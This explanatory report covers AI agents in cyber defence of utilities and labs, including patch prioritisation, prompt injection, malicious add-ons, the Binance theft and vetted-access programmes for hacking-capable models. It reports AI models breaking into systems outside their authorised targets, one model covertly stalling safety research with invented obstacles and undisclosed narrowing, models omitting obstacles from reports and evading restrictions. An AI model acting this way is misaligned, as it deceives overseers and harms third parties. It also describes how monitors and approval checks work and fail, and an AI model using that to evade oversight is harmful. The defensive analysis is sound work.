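Agents can also search the code that suppliers put into industrial equipment. Causal Security's agent, Cipher, found four flaws in EPICS, open-source control software that about 90 scientific and industrial projects use, including the ITER fusion reactor. Cipher found and tested the flaws in 3 hours and 49 minutes, according to Playtech's *Un agent AI a găsit patru vulnerabilități*. A person gave it one instruction along the way, to allow deeper testing in a safe environment, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports.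 The worst flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and could let an attacker run code on the machine. EPICS 7.0.11 fixes all four.

The security firm Forescout searched ten programs that let embedded devices communicate over networks for flaws. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) reports that Claude models and conventional tools found 99 confirmed flaws, 66 of them new, for $1,200 to $2,300 in model costs, or roughly $18 to $35 per new flaw before paying the people who checked the results. Siemens has found some of its building controllers affected.

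Forescout compared the 90 hours this took with about nine months of manual work in an earlier project. The comparison favors the new system because it used rules the team had built from its earlier findings, and seven of the ten programs had been in the earlier study. The system rediscovered only 33 of 82 known flaws, so finding none in a program would be weak evidence that the program is secure. It was better at finding memory errors than mistakes in a program's logic. Inspection cost about six times as much without source code, which is a problem for operators because suppliers seldom share it.

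Attackers can use the same methods on the same devices. In another Forescout experiment, researchers working with Claude adapted an existing exploit from one model of controller to another in about eight and a half hours, for $536. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that the AI still needed a lot of expert help. Even when a product has no supplier left to patch it, flaws found by an operator's agent are useful because the operator can block access to the device or replace it.

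Agents will find more flaws than a plant can fix during one shutdown, so an operator has to choose. Severity scores are a poor guide by themselves, since an attacker can exploit the EPICS flaws only after reaching the network that EPICS runs on. When a plant stops for only a few hours a year, the useful measure is how much harm a patch prevents per hour of shutdown:

value of a patch = chance of an attack through the flaw × harm it would do ÷ hours to install the patch

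Suppose one patch takes eight hours and fixes a flaw in the main controller that attackers have a 1 per cent chance of using, which would cause $4 million of damage. That patch prevents an expected $5,000 of damage per hour of patching. Another takes two hours and fixes a flaw in the remote-login server that attackers have a 10 per cent chance of using, which would cause $1 million of damage. It prevents an expected $50,000 per hour, so it should go first even if the flaw has a lower severity score. An agent can estimate the chances from its map of attack routes and the hours from maintenance records, but the plant's engineers have to estimate the damage.

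### AI-FORTS, C2E2 and rehearsing an attack

The US Department of Energy runs a programme called AI-FORTS to develop AI security tools for energy systems. The department's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes the programme's three aims: protecting energy systems from AI-assisted attacks, using AI to defend them, and protecting the AI that those systems use. National laboratories build the tools, utilities test them, and universities contribute research.

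C2E2, a tool from Sandia National Laboratories, uses language models to help grid operators find out when and where an attack is taking place. According to the US Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026), preparing a utility's data for this analysis used to take two months and now takes a few hours. The department also reports that C2E2 detects attacks and locates their source with 95 per cent accuracy.

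The time saved on data could matter a lot to a utility with few staff. The 95 per cent accuracy figure is harder to use, because the department does not say how often C2E2 raises a false alarm. If the tool checked a grid once an hour and wrongly reported an attack in 5 per cent of the hours without one, it would raise about 440 false alarms a year. If the figure refers only to locating confirmed attacks, a repair crew would go to the wrong place once in 20 attacks, which is tolerable. Sandia will next work on hallucinations, which could make the tool miss a real attack or report one that did not happen.

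Operators can also rehearse attacks. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested a system called ALOHA on a simulated water treatment plant that it runs for CISA. According to PNNL (2026), ALOHA rebuilt a complex attack of more than 100 steps in three hours. The laboratory says this would usually take weeks, but that is a general estimate, not a timed comparison. ALOHA adapts the attack to the plant's own hardware and software, suggests protections and then attacks again to find what they missed.

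A good rehearsal has to adapt as a real attacker would. In a summer 2025 simulation, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model detected that one of its tools had failed and switched to another known technique. A fixed script like the one the attackers apparently used in Poland would have stopped there, leaving the operators overconfident in their defences.

The harm a wrong shutdown could cause is one reason to keep these agents away from a plant's controls. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn of two other dangers: an AI model of an industrial process can drift from how the process actually behaves, and AI can lead people or systems to bypass safety procedures.

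### A year without a patch

A hypothetical substation supplies a town of 20,000 people. In January, the maker of its remote terminal unit (RTU) releases a patch for a flaw that lets anyone who can open the unit's settings page take it over. Installing the patch requires shutting down the substation, and the next planned shutdown is a year away. The utility gives an AI agent the site's drawings, the firewall settings, a month of recorded network traffic and access to a spare RTU on a test bench. The agent has no connection to the live substation.

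The drawings show 13 devices, but the agent finds 14 in the recordings. The extra one is a mobile modem that a contractor left after a repair. The agent then works out four routes to the settings page: the modem, an old firewall rule that lets office computers in, the RTU maker's remote-support login, and the control room's own connection.

The agent proposes a barrier for each route, and the utility's engineers approve them. A technician removes the modem, and an engineer deletes the office rule. The support login stays off until someone in the control room turns it on for an agreed job, and it requires a second proof of identity. A filter on the control room's connection lets through the messages that daily operation needs and blocks the settings page. None of this alters the RTU or requires a shutdown.

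Before anyone installs the filter, the agent tests it on the bench. It replays the month of recordings, and the filter blocks nothing the substation needs. But the maintenance log lists a yearly relay check that fell outside that month and uses a type of message the filter would reject, so the agent adds a temporary permission for it. The agent then tries to open the spare RTU's settings page through the two remaining routes, and fails. Finally, the engineers switch the filter off, simulate a line fault and confirm that the relay still opens the breaker. So a failed filter might leave the control room without a view of the substation, but it could not disable the town's protection against a dangerous fault.

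If each open route gives attackers an independent 5 per cent chance of taking over the RTU during the year, four open routes give them an overall chance of about 19 per cent (1 − 0.95^4). The barriers close two routes, and if they cut the chance on each of the other two to 1 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 2 per cent. Bringing the shutdown forward by three months instead would have reduced it to about 14 per cent.

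The control room's connection is the hardest route to protect, because the filter has to let ordinary commands through. An intruder who took over the control room could still open breakers by sending valid messages, much as the models in Booz Allen's laboratory could have used the SCADA gateway. The engineers could limit the damage by requiring someone on site to confirm any command that would cut off the whole town. That would also slow the control room down in an emergency, so the people who run the grid should decide whether to require it.

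### Running by hand and restoring quickly

The harm from an attack depends on how long the service is down as well as on whether the attack succeeds. If a takeover of the RTU always cuts off the town, then:

expected outage per year = chance of a takeover × hours to restore service

The British plant was offline for four days, which is a reasonable estimate for a slow recovery. Six hours is an ambitious but plausible target for a utility that has prepared.

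| | Four days to restore | Six hours to restore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No barriers (19% chance) | 17.8 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Barriers in place (2% chance) | 1.9 hours | 0.1 hours |

Quick restoration belongs in a hardening plan because it cuts the expected outage slightly more than the barriers do and also helps against attacks that nobody foresaw. Attackers currently have the advantage in speed, which Simonovich describes as "minutes to exploit, months to recover".

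Operating equipment by hand keeps the service going while technicians repair the controls. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency told water utilities to keep that ability, according to Turan. Manual operation requires valves that a person can turn, gauges that don't depend on the network, and staff who have practised. A utility that automated its sites to save on wages may have lost all three. An agent can draft the procedures from drawings and past logs and run drills on a simulated plant, but operators have to check on site whether the valves still turn.

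Restoration also requires working hardware. A backup of a controller's program can't be restored to a controller that no longer starts, and the attackers in Poland left many devices in that state. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, which gives the lessons CISA and the Department of Energy drew from the attack, advises planning for equipment that stops working. In practice that means keeping spare units already set up with the right software and their own passwords.

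After an attack, an agent could save time by comparing the program in each controller with the last verified copy, so that technicians replace only what the attackers changed. It should not rely on the operator's screens, since an intruder may have altered them too. Utilities also need to know whether the water they supplied during the attack was safe, and a laboratory sample is better evidence of that than a stored reading.

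Small utilities may not be able to afford spare controllers or enough staff to run several sites by hand. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that support grew after the summer's attacks for stricter oversight of water utilities and more money for them. An AI agent makes the engineering work cheaper, but the utility still has to buy the parts and pay someone to install them.

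## How a defending agent can fail or be turned

An agent that has mapped every route into a substation holds information an intruder could use. If it can also change code and cut connections, it becomes a target itself, since whoever controls the agent gets its permissions. The agent can also do damage with those permissions by mistake. If it misreads an alert, it can repeat the error on every similar alert that night and disconnect a server each time, whereas a tired analyst who misreads an alert closes one ticket wrongly.

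*Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to NIST by the Washington think tank FDD, describes most failures of AI agents as "authority failures", in which someone allowed the agent to do something it should never have been able to do. FDD recommends starting from the worst outcome an agent could cause and designing the system to rule it out. That helps less against an agent that stays within its permissions but does its job badly.

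### Planted instructions

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. When an operator asks an agent to summarise the day's failed logins, the request and the login records arrive in the same form, and nothing reliably marks which text the model should obey. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that the problem may be impossible to remove entirely, according to FDD.

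Security agents are unusually exposed to text written by attackers. An office assistant mostly reads what colleagues wrote, while a triage agent mostly reads emails, files and log entries that hostile outsiders produced. An attacker can put text in front of the agent without first breaking in, because a log of failed logins keeps whatever user name a visitor typed, a support ticket contains whatever the customer wrote, and source code includes its authors' comments.

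FDD cites analysts who found agents already using prompt injection on one another, pushing their targets to delete their own accounts or run financial schemes. Those were not security agents, and FDD gives no case of a security agent falling victim.

An attacker can also keep trying. If an agent ignores planted instructions 99 per cent of the time and its failures are independent, someone who plants 100 of them has a 63 per cent chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99^100). The attempts leave traces, because a sentence addressed to an AI looks out of place in, for example, a list of user names. A fixed rule can flag such text, and planted instructions cannot change the rule.

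### Tampered add-ons

Agents often gain abilities through add-ons that other people wrote. FDD reports that in February 2026 the security firm Koi found 824 malicious add-ons among about 10,700 on ClawHub, an add-on marketplace. The malicious add-ons secretly gave their creators access to everything the agent could reach. An agent with five add-ons picked at random would have had a one-in-three chance of carrying at least one of these. A security team would choose more carefully, but it has to treat every add-on and update as software that runs with the agent's full permissions.

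An agent can also introduce a malicious component itself. OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a code change co-written by Anthropic's Claude Opus that added a malicious package to an autonomous cryptocurrency trading program, giving thieves access to users' wallets. Agents that write patches routinely make this kind of change. A lab could let its patching agent edit code freely but require a review before it adds any outside package, which would delay only a small share of fixes.

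### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using the exchange's own AI as one of their tools. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies it.

The attackers prepared for months, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered installer while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who the engineer's colleagues were. In September a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to download a programming "assignment" onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that Binance's security software did not recognise.

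On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One of those machines held a token that allowed its owner to deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to run a script that reached the service that signs transfers. Tracing firms quoted in KBC's *AI could increase cyber-heists, experts warn* said the attackers moved most of the money within about 20 minutes.

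Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the new element in the Binance hack was the victim's use of AI, not the attacker's. Segal considered every other step classic: a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. Segal added that people have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI models, but far less time asking what they can do with their targets' own AI tools.

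The public facts fit that reading, but Binance has not said which function of the tool the attackers abused, as Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) points out. Nothing suggests that the tool was a security agent. It may have run commands on colleagues' machines, or it may only have helped the attackers find their way around Binance's systems. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, and an outside review by Mandiant and two other firms may show how the attackers used it. A security agent usually reaches more machines than a coding assistant does, so attackers would probably gain more from abusing one than they gained from this tool.

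In the Binance hack, the exchange's own systems signed the withdrawals, and its wallet keys never leaked. In The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi says that a secure key hardly matters once someone controls software that is allowed to sign. Similarly, if a security agent is allowed to request decrypted model weights, anyone who hijacks the agent can request them too. That is why the agent in the access-review example could not open the weights.

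Segal also proposes that companies promise in advance not to punish engineers who report a suspicious job interview, a cheap fix that doesn't involve AI. These engineers have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the interview means admitting they were looking for work elsewhere. Segal does not claim that anyone at Binance kept quiet, but at least 20 days passed between the infection and the attackers' use of the AI tool, so an early report would have helped a great deal.

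### Going beyond the task

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Defenders who use agents to attack their own networks run a similar risk. An agent told to check whether an outsider could reach a utility's pumps might continue into a supplier's network, which the utility has no right to test.

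A model that stays within its authorised target in one test may still overreach in another. OpenAI tested whether models given hard or impossible tasks go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

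Part of the difficulty is that defenders want a persistent agent. The agent found the file-transfer flaw at the fictional engineering firm only because it tried again after its first attempt failed. Mint reports that OpenAI faced a trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model whose release it cancelled, between making the model less inclined to give up on hard tasks and keeping it within its authority.

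Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends two precautions that take almost no effort. The prompt should give boundaries as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a description may be false. Someone should also check beforehand that the task can be done, since agents given an impossible task often look for another way to finish it.

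### Poor work without a word

In August 2026 OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra kept stalling on safety research. It added needless preconditions, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days until the researchers switched models.

OpenAI published its investigation on 4 November, and thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes it at length. The researchers built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the hidden scoring items in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the other, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour in most of the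 stalled sessions that researchers had first reported.

The model's written reasoning hints at the cause. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, says that the gap narrowed only from 6 points to 4.7 when OpenAI left out open refusals and runs in which Astra had explicitly decided to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points when OpenAI left out every run that contained even a passing ethical doubt. OpenAI found no sign that the model was strategically obstructing the research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, but has not established the cause. Neel Nanda, a researcher quoted by thezvi, objected that an aligned model would just tell the user it did not want to help.

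For a defender, whether an agent discloses that it is holding back matters more than why it does so. The study did not cover defensive security work, but that work includes many of the same activities, such as writing exploits and attacking filters. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra narrowed the analysis in a study of exploits without clearly saying why. When hosted models openly refused to help Hugging Face's investigators, the team found another model. If the models had skipped part of the log without saying so, the team would have had an incomplete list of stolen credentials and no reason to doubt it.

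Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, and a utility would naturally give that instruction to an agent working near its pumps. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November models also omit known obstacles from their reports more often than Astra did.

An agent's report of "no flaws found" is weak evidence by itself. The operator can ask the agent to list every file and every hour of logs it examined, and have an ordinary program compare that list with the files and logs that exist. This catches skipped work, but not careless work.

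### One model, one blind spot

The Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the built-in software of its Coldcard bitcoin wallets. The tools missed a critical flaw in how two components worked together, and attackers later stole more than $100 million, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026). The loss fell on one company's customers, but a similar failure could cause much wider losses if thousands of organisations relied on the same reviewer.

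Suppose 1,000 waterworks use AI agents, each with a 5 per cent chance of missing any given kind of attack. If their errors are independent, a given attack gets past about 50 of them. If they all use one model, the attack gets past all 1,000 or none, and the average is still 50. But if attackers can choose from 20 kinds of attack, the shared model has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of missing at least one, which would then work against all 1,000 waterworks.

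Sharing a model also has an advantage, since one correction protects every user at once. A small utility is better off with a strong shared model than with a weak one of its own. The sensible compromise is to use the best available model for the main work and a model from a different developer to recheck a sample. This takes extra computing, and a person has to resolve the cases where the two models disagree.

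### What the safeguards cost

Narrow permissions give the most protection, because they limit the damage whether an agent is hijacked, misled or wrong. FDD endorses the principle of least agency, under which an agent gets only as much autonomy as its task requires. Much of the work and disruption comes at the start. From April 2026 Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone had allowed it. It also reassigned about 150 product engineers and paused most new product features as part of a wider push on security, privacy and reliability. Smaller disruptions recur whenever an emergency requires a permission that nobody foresaw.

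Separating the agent that proposes an action from the one that approves it guards against planted instructions. The proposing agent reads the raw logs. The approving agent receives only the requested action, a few facts in a fixed format and the rules, so a sentence hidden in a log should not reach it. The approval step adds seconds. Because the approving agent has less information about the case, it will reject some good proposals. If both agents run on the same model, they may have the same weaknesses.

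Anthropic uses a related check in its test environments, where a classifier looks for attempts to break out. When the classifier detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm therefore ends a legitimate task. Bensinger reports that OpenAI warned customers that its extra checks on Astra "can sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity".

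Human sign-off adds minutes or hours, so it belongs on steps that nobody can undo, such as wiping a server, deleting logs or changing the approval rules. People also approve things they should not. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing warnings.

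Tamper-proof records add almost no delay. The agent sends an entry for each thing it reads, proposes or does to a separate store that accepts additions but no changes. Each agent needs its own identity, because investigators cannot tell from a shared account which agent acted, or whether a person did. Records can prevent harm only if a person or program reads them promptly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company added monitoring of the whole course of a task after a long-running model took unwanted actions in internal use. Such monitoring can catch a harmful series of steps that each look harmless.

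A security team can check whether an agent still works by planting attacks for it to catch. Suppose the agent normally catches 90 per cent of planted attacks and the team plants 20 a week. If the team investigates whenever the agent catches 15 or fewer, it will raise a false alarm in about 4 per cent of weeks, or about twice a year. If tampering or a bad update cuts the agent's true detection rate to 60 per cent, the team will notice within a week about 95 per cent of the time. FDD wants tests repeated after every significant model update, which would delay the deployment of better models. The results may also overstate the performance of a model that recognises a test, and thezvi's post on GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

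### Act at once or wait for a person

These delays matter most when someone is copying the weights. In the earlier example, a thief has compressed a one-terabyte file 16-fold, to 62.5 gigabytes. If the lab's agent may cut the connection by itself, it does so a minute after the copying starts. If it has to wait for a person, the connection stays open for two and a half hours. According to Mint, OpenAI took roughly that long in September 2026 to stop a training run after its monitor reported that a model had got round its internet restrictions. The monitor had needed only 15 minutes to report it.

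| Limit on outgoing data | Copied if the agent acts alone | Copied if a person must approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (10 gigabits a second) | all | all |
| 10 megabytes a second | 1% | all |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 0.01% | 1.4% |

Letting the agent act on its own saves the weights only in the middle row. Without a limit, the file is stolen in 50 seconds, before even the fast agent reacts. Under the strict limit, a person has about a week to respond. A lab should therefore tighten the limit before it widens the agent's permissions, especially because planted text cannot change a hardware limit.

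Servers that answer customers need a looser limit, so the agent should be able to act alone there. The lab can let it close connections but never open them or grant access. Anyone who hijacked or misled the agent could then cause an outage but could not use it to fetch the weights file. Outages also do harm. If the agent wrongly cut connections for half an hour a day, that would add up to about 180 hours a year, which customers would hardly notice on one server among hundreds but would certainly notice across the whole service.

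Binance's experience supports allowing an emergency stop without several people's agreement, though requiring that agreement is a good rule for releasing money or weights. The thieves had given themselves lasting permissions on the blockchain, which stopping withdrawals did not cancel. Binance splits control of its wallet keys among several parties, so no single key could cancel the permissions quickly. Mynavi News reports that the company removed them at 00:10 UTC, about four hours after a wave of transfers began at 20:05.

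The operator also has to decide what happens if the agent cuts a connection at night and nobody answers the phone. For a server that holds weights, the connection should stay closed until someone answers. At a waterworks, the agent should leave the pumps running and keep calling.

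## Giving defenders the strongest models first

Operators set their agents' permissions, but they can only run those agents on models that AI companies make available to them. Since early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected defenders, but not the public, access to their strongest models for hacking. They want to give defenders a head start by letting them use these capabilities before attackers can.

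### When a head start is long enough

A head start protects a system from a flaw only if the fix is running there before attackers get the same capability:

days to find the flaw + days to write the fix + days to install it < length of the head start

Two hypothetical cases show how much the last term matters. In both, the head start lasts six months, or 183 days. A browser updates itself within a week. Plants can update an industrial controller only during a major shutdown, which each plant has once every three years, with the plants' shutdowns spread evenly over that period.

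| | Browser | Controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the flaw | 30 days | 30 days |
| Write and test the fix | 14 days | 60 days |
| Install it everywhere | 7 days | up to 1,095 days |
| Total | 51 days | up to 1,185 days |
| Systems protected when the head start ends | nearly all | about 8% |

If AI cut finding and writing to a day each, the controller's 8 per cent would rise only to about 17 per cent. Doubling the head start to a year would raise it to about 25 per cent. Plants can do much better if operators don't wait for the patch and instead block the routes to the device once an agent has found the flaw, as the engineers did at the imaginary substation. If that takes another 30 days, the routes are blocked by day 60.

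Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built working exploits for 8 of them by itself. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it built 8 complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models also built some exploits with their safeguards off. Once attackers have a comparable model, plants still waiting for a shutdown to install a fix may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

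### The access programmes

In February 2026, OpenAI started a programme to verify defenders' identities. Verified users met fewer refusals, but OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still banned stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission. In April, OpenAI began extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The most thoroughly vetted users could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can look for flaws in compiled software without its source code. This is useful to utilities, whose suppliers seldom share their code.

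Anthropic started with a much smaller group, giving Mythos Preview in early April to about 50 Project Glasswing partners, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). On 2 June it invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, adding the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than an attack on a small town's waterworks would.

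Both companies have since sorted defenders into tiers. The table shows Anthropic's terms at the start of December 2026, from its *Cyber Verification Program*, and the terms OpenAI set for Daybreak in August, from its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations, and individuals with a paid plan | Incident response, malware analysis, checking that a flaw is real | No attack tools |
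| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Building exploits, authorised attacks on networks | Background checks and proof of past work |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | The US government takes part in each review |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | General models without the outer safety filters | The model itself still refuses most attack work |
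| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations | Models trained for security research | For teams whose authorised work needs them |

On OpenAI's own set of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with all its safeguards and 2 per cent under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red tier's model, completed 95 per cent. Blue should be enough for a utility that wants to review code or investigate an alert, but a utility that wants to confirm that an attack route works by using it probably needs Red, or a testing firm that has it.

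Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand was making Red Team decisions take longer. Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier without a new review for current models. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for that tier, and Anthropic directs most operators to Defense. From 15 December, Defense users must log in with a method that resists phishing and give up long-lived access keys. That is sound practice, but a utility with one part-time computer technician may find it difficult.

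Public versions remain more limited. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated "critical" for hacking ability, it blocked tasks such as building exploits and promised trusted Daybreak users more access later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

### Why hold a model back

Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. In May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing models like Mythos, and that it expected rivals to build such models soon. If both are true, the useful choice is which defenders get access first, and Anthropic chose those whose code many others run. A small utility outside Glasswing still benefits when Cisco fixes a flaw in the routers the utility uses.

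By August, Anthropic had found a way to let more defenders use Mythos without giving them direct access to it. It reasoned that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer a model directly. A customer of a security product that runs Mythos in the background receives a suggested patch or an alert, but cannot ask for an exploit.

OpenAI puts more weight on who the user is. In its April announcement, it said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and proposed relying on identity checks and other objective criteria. In practice, the two companies' approaches have become more similar. Anthropic now accepts individuals, and OpenAI reserves its most permissive models for users it has vetted.

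### The back of the queue

Volunteer maintainers and small utilities have the least time and money, and both programmes reached them late. Their head start, if any, depended on when attackers got a comparable model. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). If Z.ai kept to that schedule, the first Glasswing partners had about 143 days before anyone could download GLM-5.3, and the June group had at most 87.

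OpenAI announced its offer to small operators on 3 September, when attackers could already download a strong model. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support to groups including water and grid operators, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. OpenAI aims for them to use it within six months. A pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among thousands of US public bodies, adds hands-on help.

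OpenAI's offer addresses the complaint about cost better than the one about time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. Defenders can't use it to pay a technician to drive to a pumping station and remove a modem.

Help for maintainers works best when it includes people. In Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, experts check the models' findings and test the fixes before a maintainer sees them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* counts 1,885 findings in 65 projects, 661 patches and 458 accepted fixes, or about one accepted fix for every four findings. By early November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported to them, or about one in eight. The two counts start at different stages and cover different projects,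 but OpenAI's higher rate is what one would expect if maintainers are short of labour.

National agencies can also search for software flaws on behalf of organisations that cannot do so themselves. CERT Polska used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. The maker's fixes stopped attacks that the agency had already observed, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Attackers had evidently acted first, without waiting for a better model, so giving defenders stronger models first does not guarantee that they will find a particular flaw before attackers do.

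### Companies as gatekeepers

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets their models, and they earn money from the defenders they admit. Newcomer, a technology investment newsletter, expects security to become a major line of business for both companies. Its article *OpenAI & Anthropic Could Profit from Cyber-Defense Tools* notes that customers may have little choice about buying protection "from the people who caused the problem".

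The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company may refuse applicants if it can't confirm their identity or if their work isn't defensive. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it weighs the risk that a government could force an organisation to hand over access. It could therefore refuse a water company because of the country the company is in, which the company can't change.

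Published criteria are a partial answer, since applicants can see what is missing and try again after seven days. Those Anthropic rejects can still use its public models to review code and sort alerts. The companies also no longer decide alone. The US government had Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shortly after their launch in June and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). This gives the decision some public authority in the United States, but it does little for utilities elsewhere, except where a company gives foreign agencies access, as OpenAI has done for those of France, Germany, Poland and Ukraine.

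When a programme refuses defenders or a filter blocks them, they can turn to open models, as Hugging Face did in July. A developer mentioned by SiliconANGLE said the Chinese model Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical bugs for $250 after American models had refused the work. This is one person's claim, but a programme partly fails in its purpose if it pushes honest defenders onto other models.

### The key that leaked in April 2026

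Every organisation with access is another place where access can leak. The first known leak came within weeks of Glasswing's launch, when the data-labelling contractors, who were not partners, gained two weeks of access to Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is, their requests ran through the vendor's environment and reached no customer data.

A two-week head start is about a tenth as long as the one Glasswing's first partners had. Leaks become more likely as more members join. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a key in any month, at least one would lose a key in 86 per cent of months (1 − 0.999^2000).

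A developer can cancel a leaked key. Anthropic's verification programme limits each key to seven days, which would have halved the April exposure unless the contractors had obtained a second key the same way. Anthropic also keeps users' requests so that it can look for misuse. A programme with thousands of members can withstand frequent leaks if each leak is brief and the developer sees what the intruder asked the model. Developers should therefore judge their programmes by how quickly they notice a leak, and in April the warning came from outside the developer.

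### How far behind open models are

Nobody can revoke access to a model once its weights have been downloaded, so the gap between the best closed and open-weight models sets an upper limit on any head start for defenders. Several groups have measured this gap.

| Measurement | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
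| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Release dates, against Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | just under 5 months |

The first three rows come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the fourth from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for the research group Epoch AI. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its tests to get the best out of them. It trusts the shorter lag, which is based on 70 tasks, more than the longer one, which is based on a few simulated networks.

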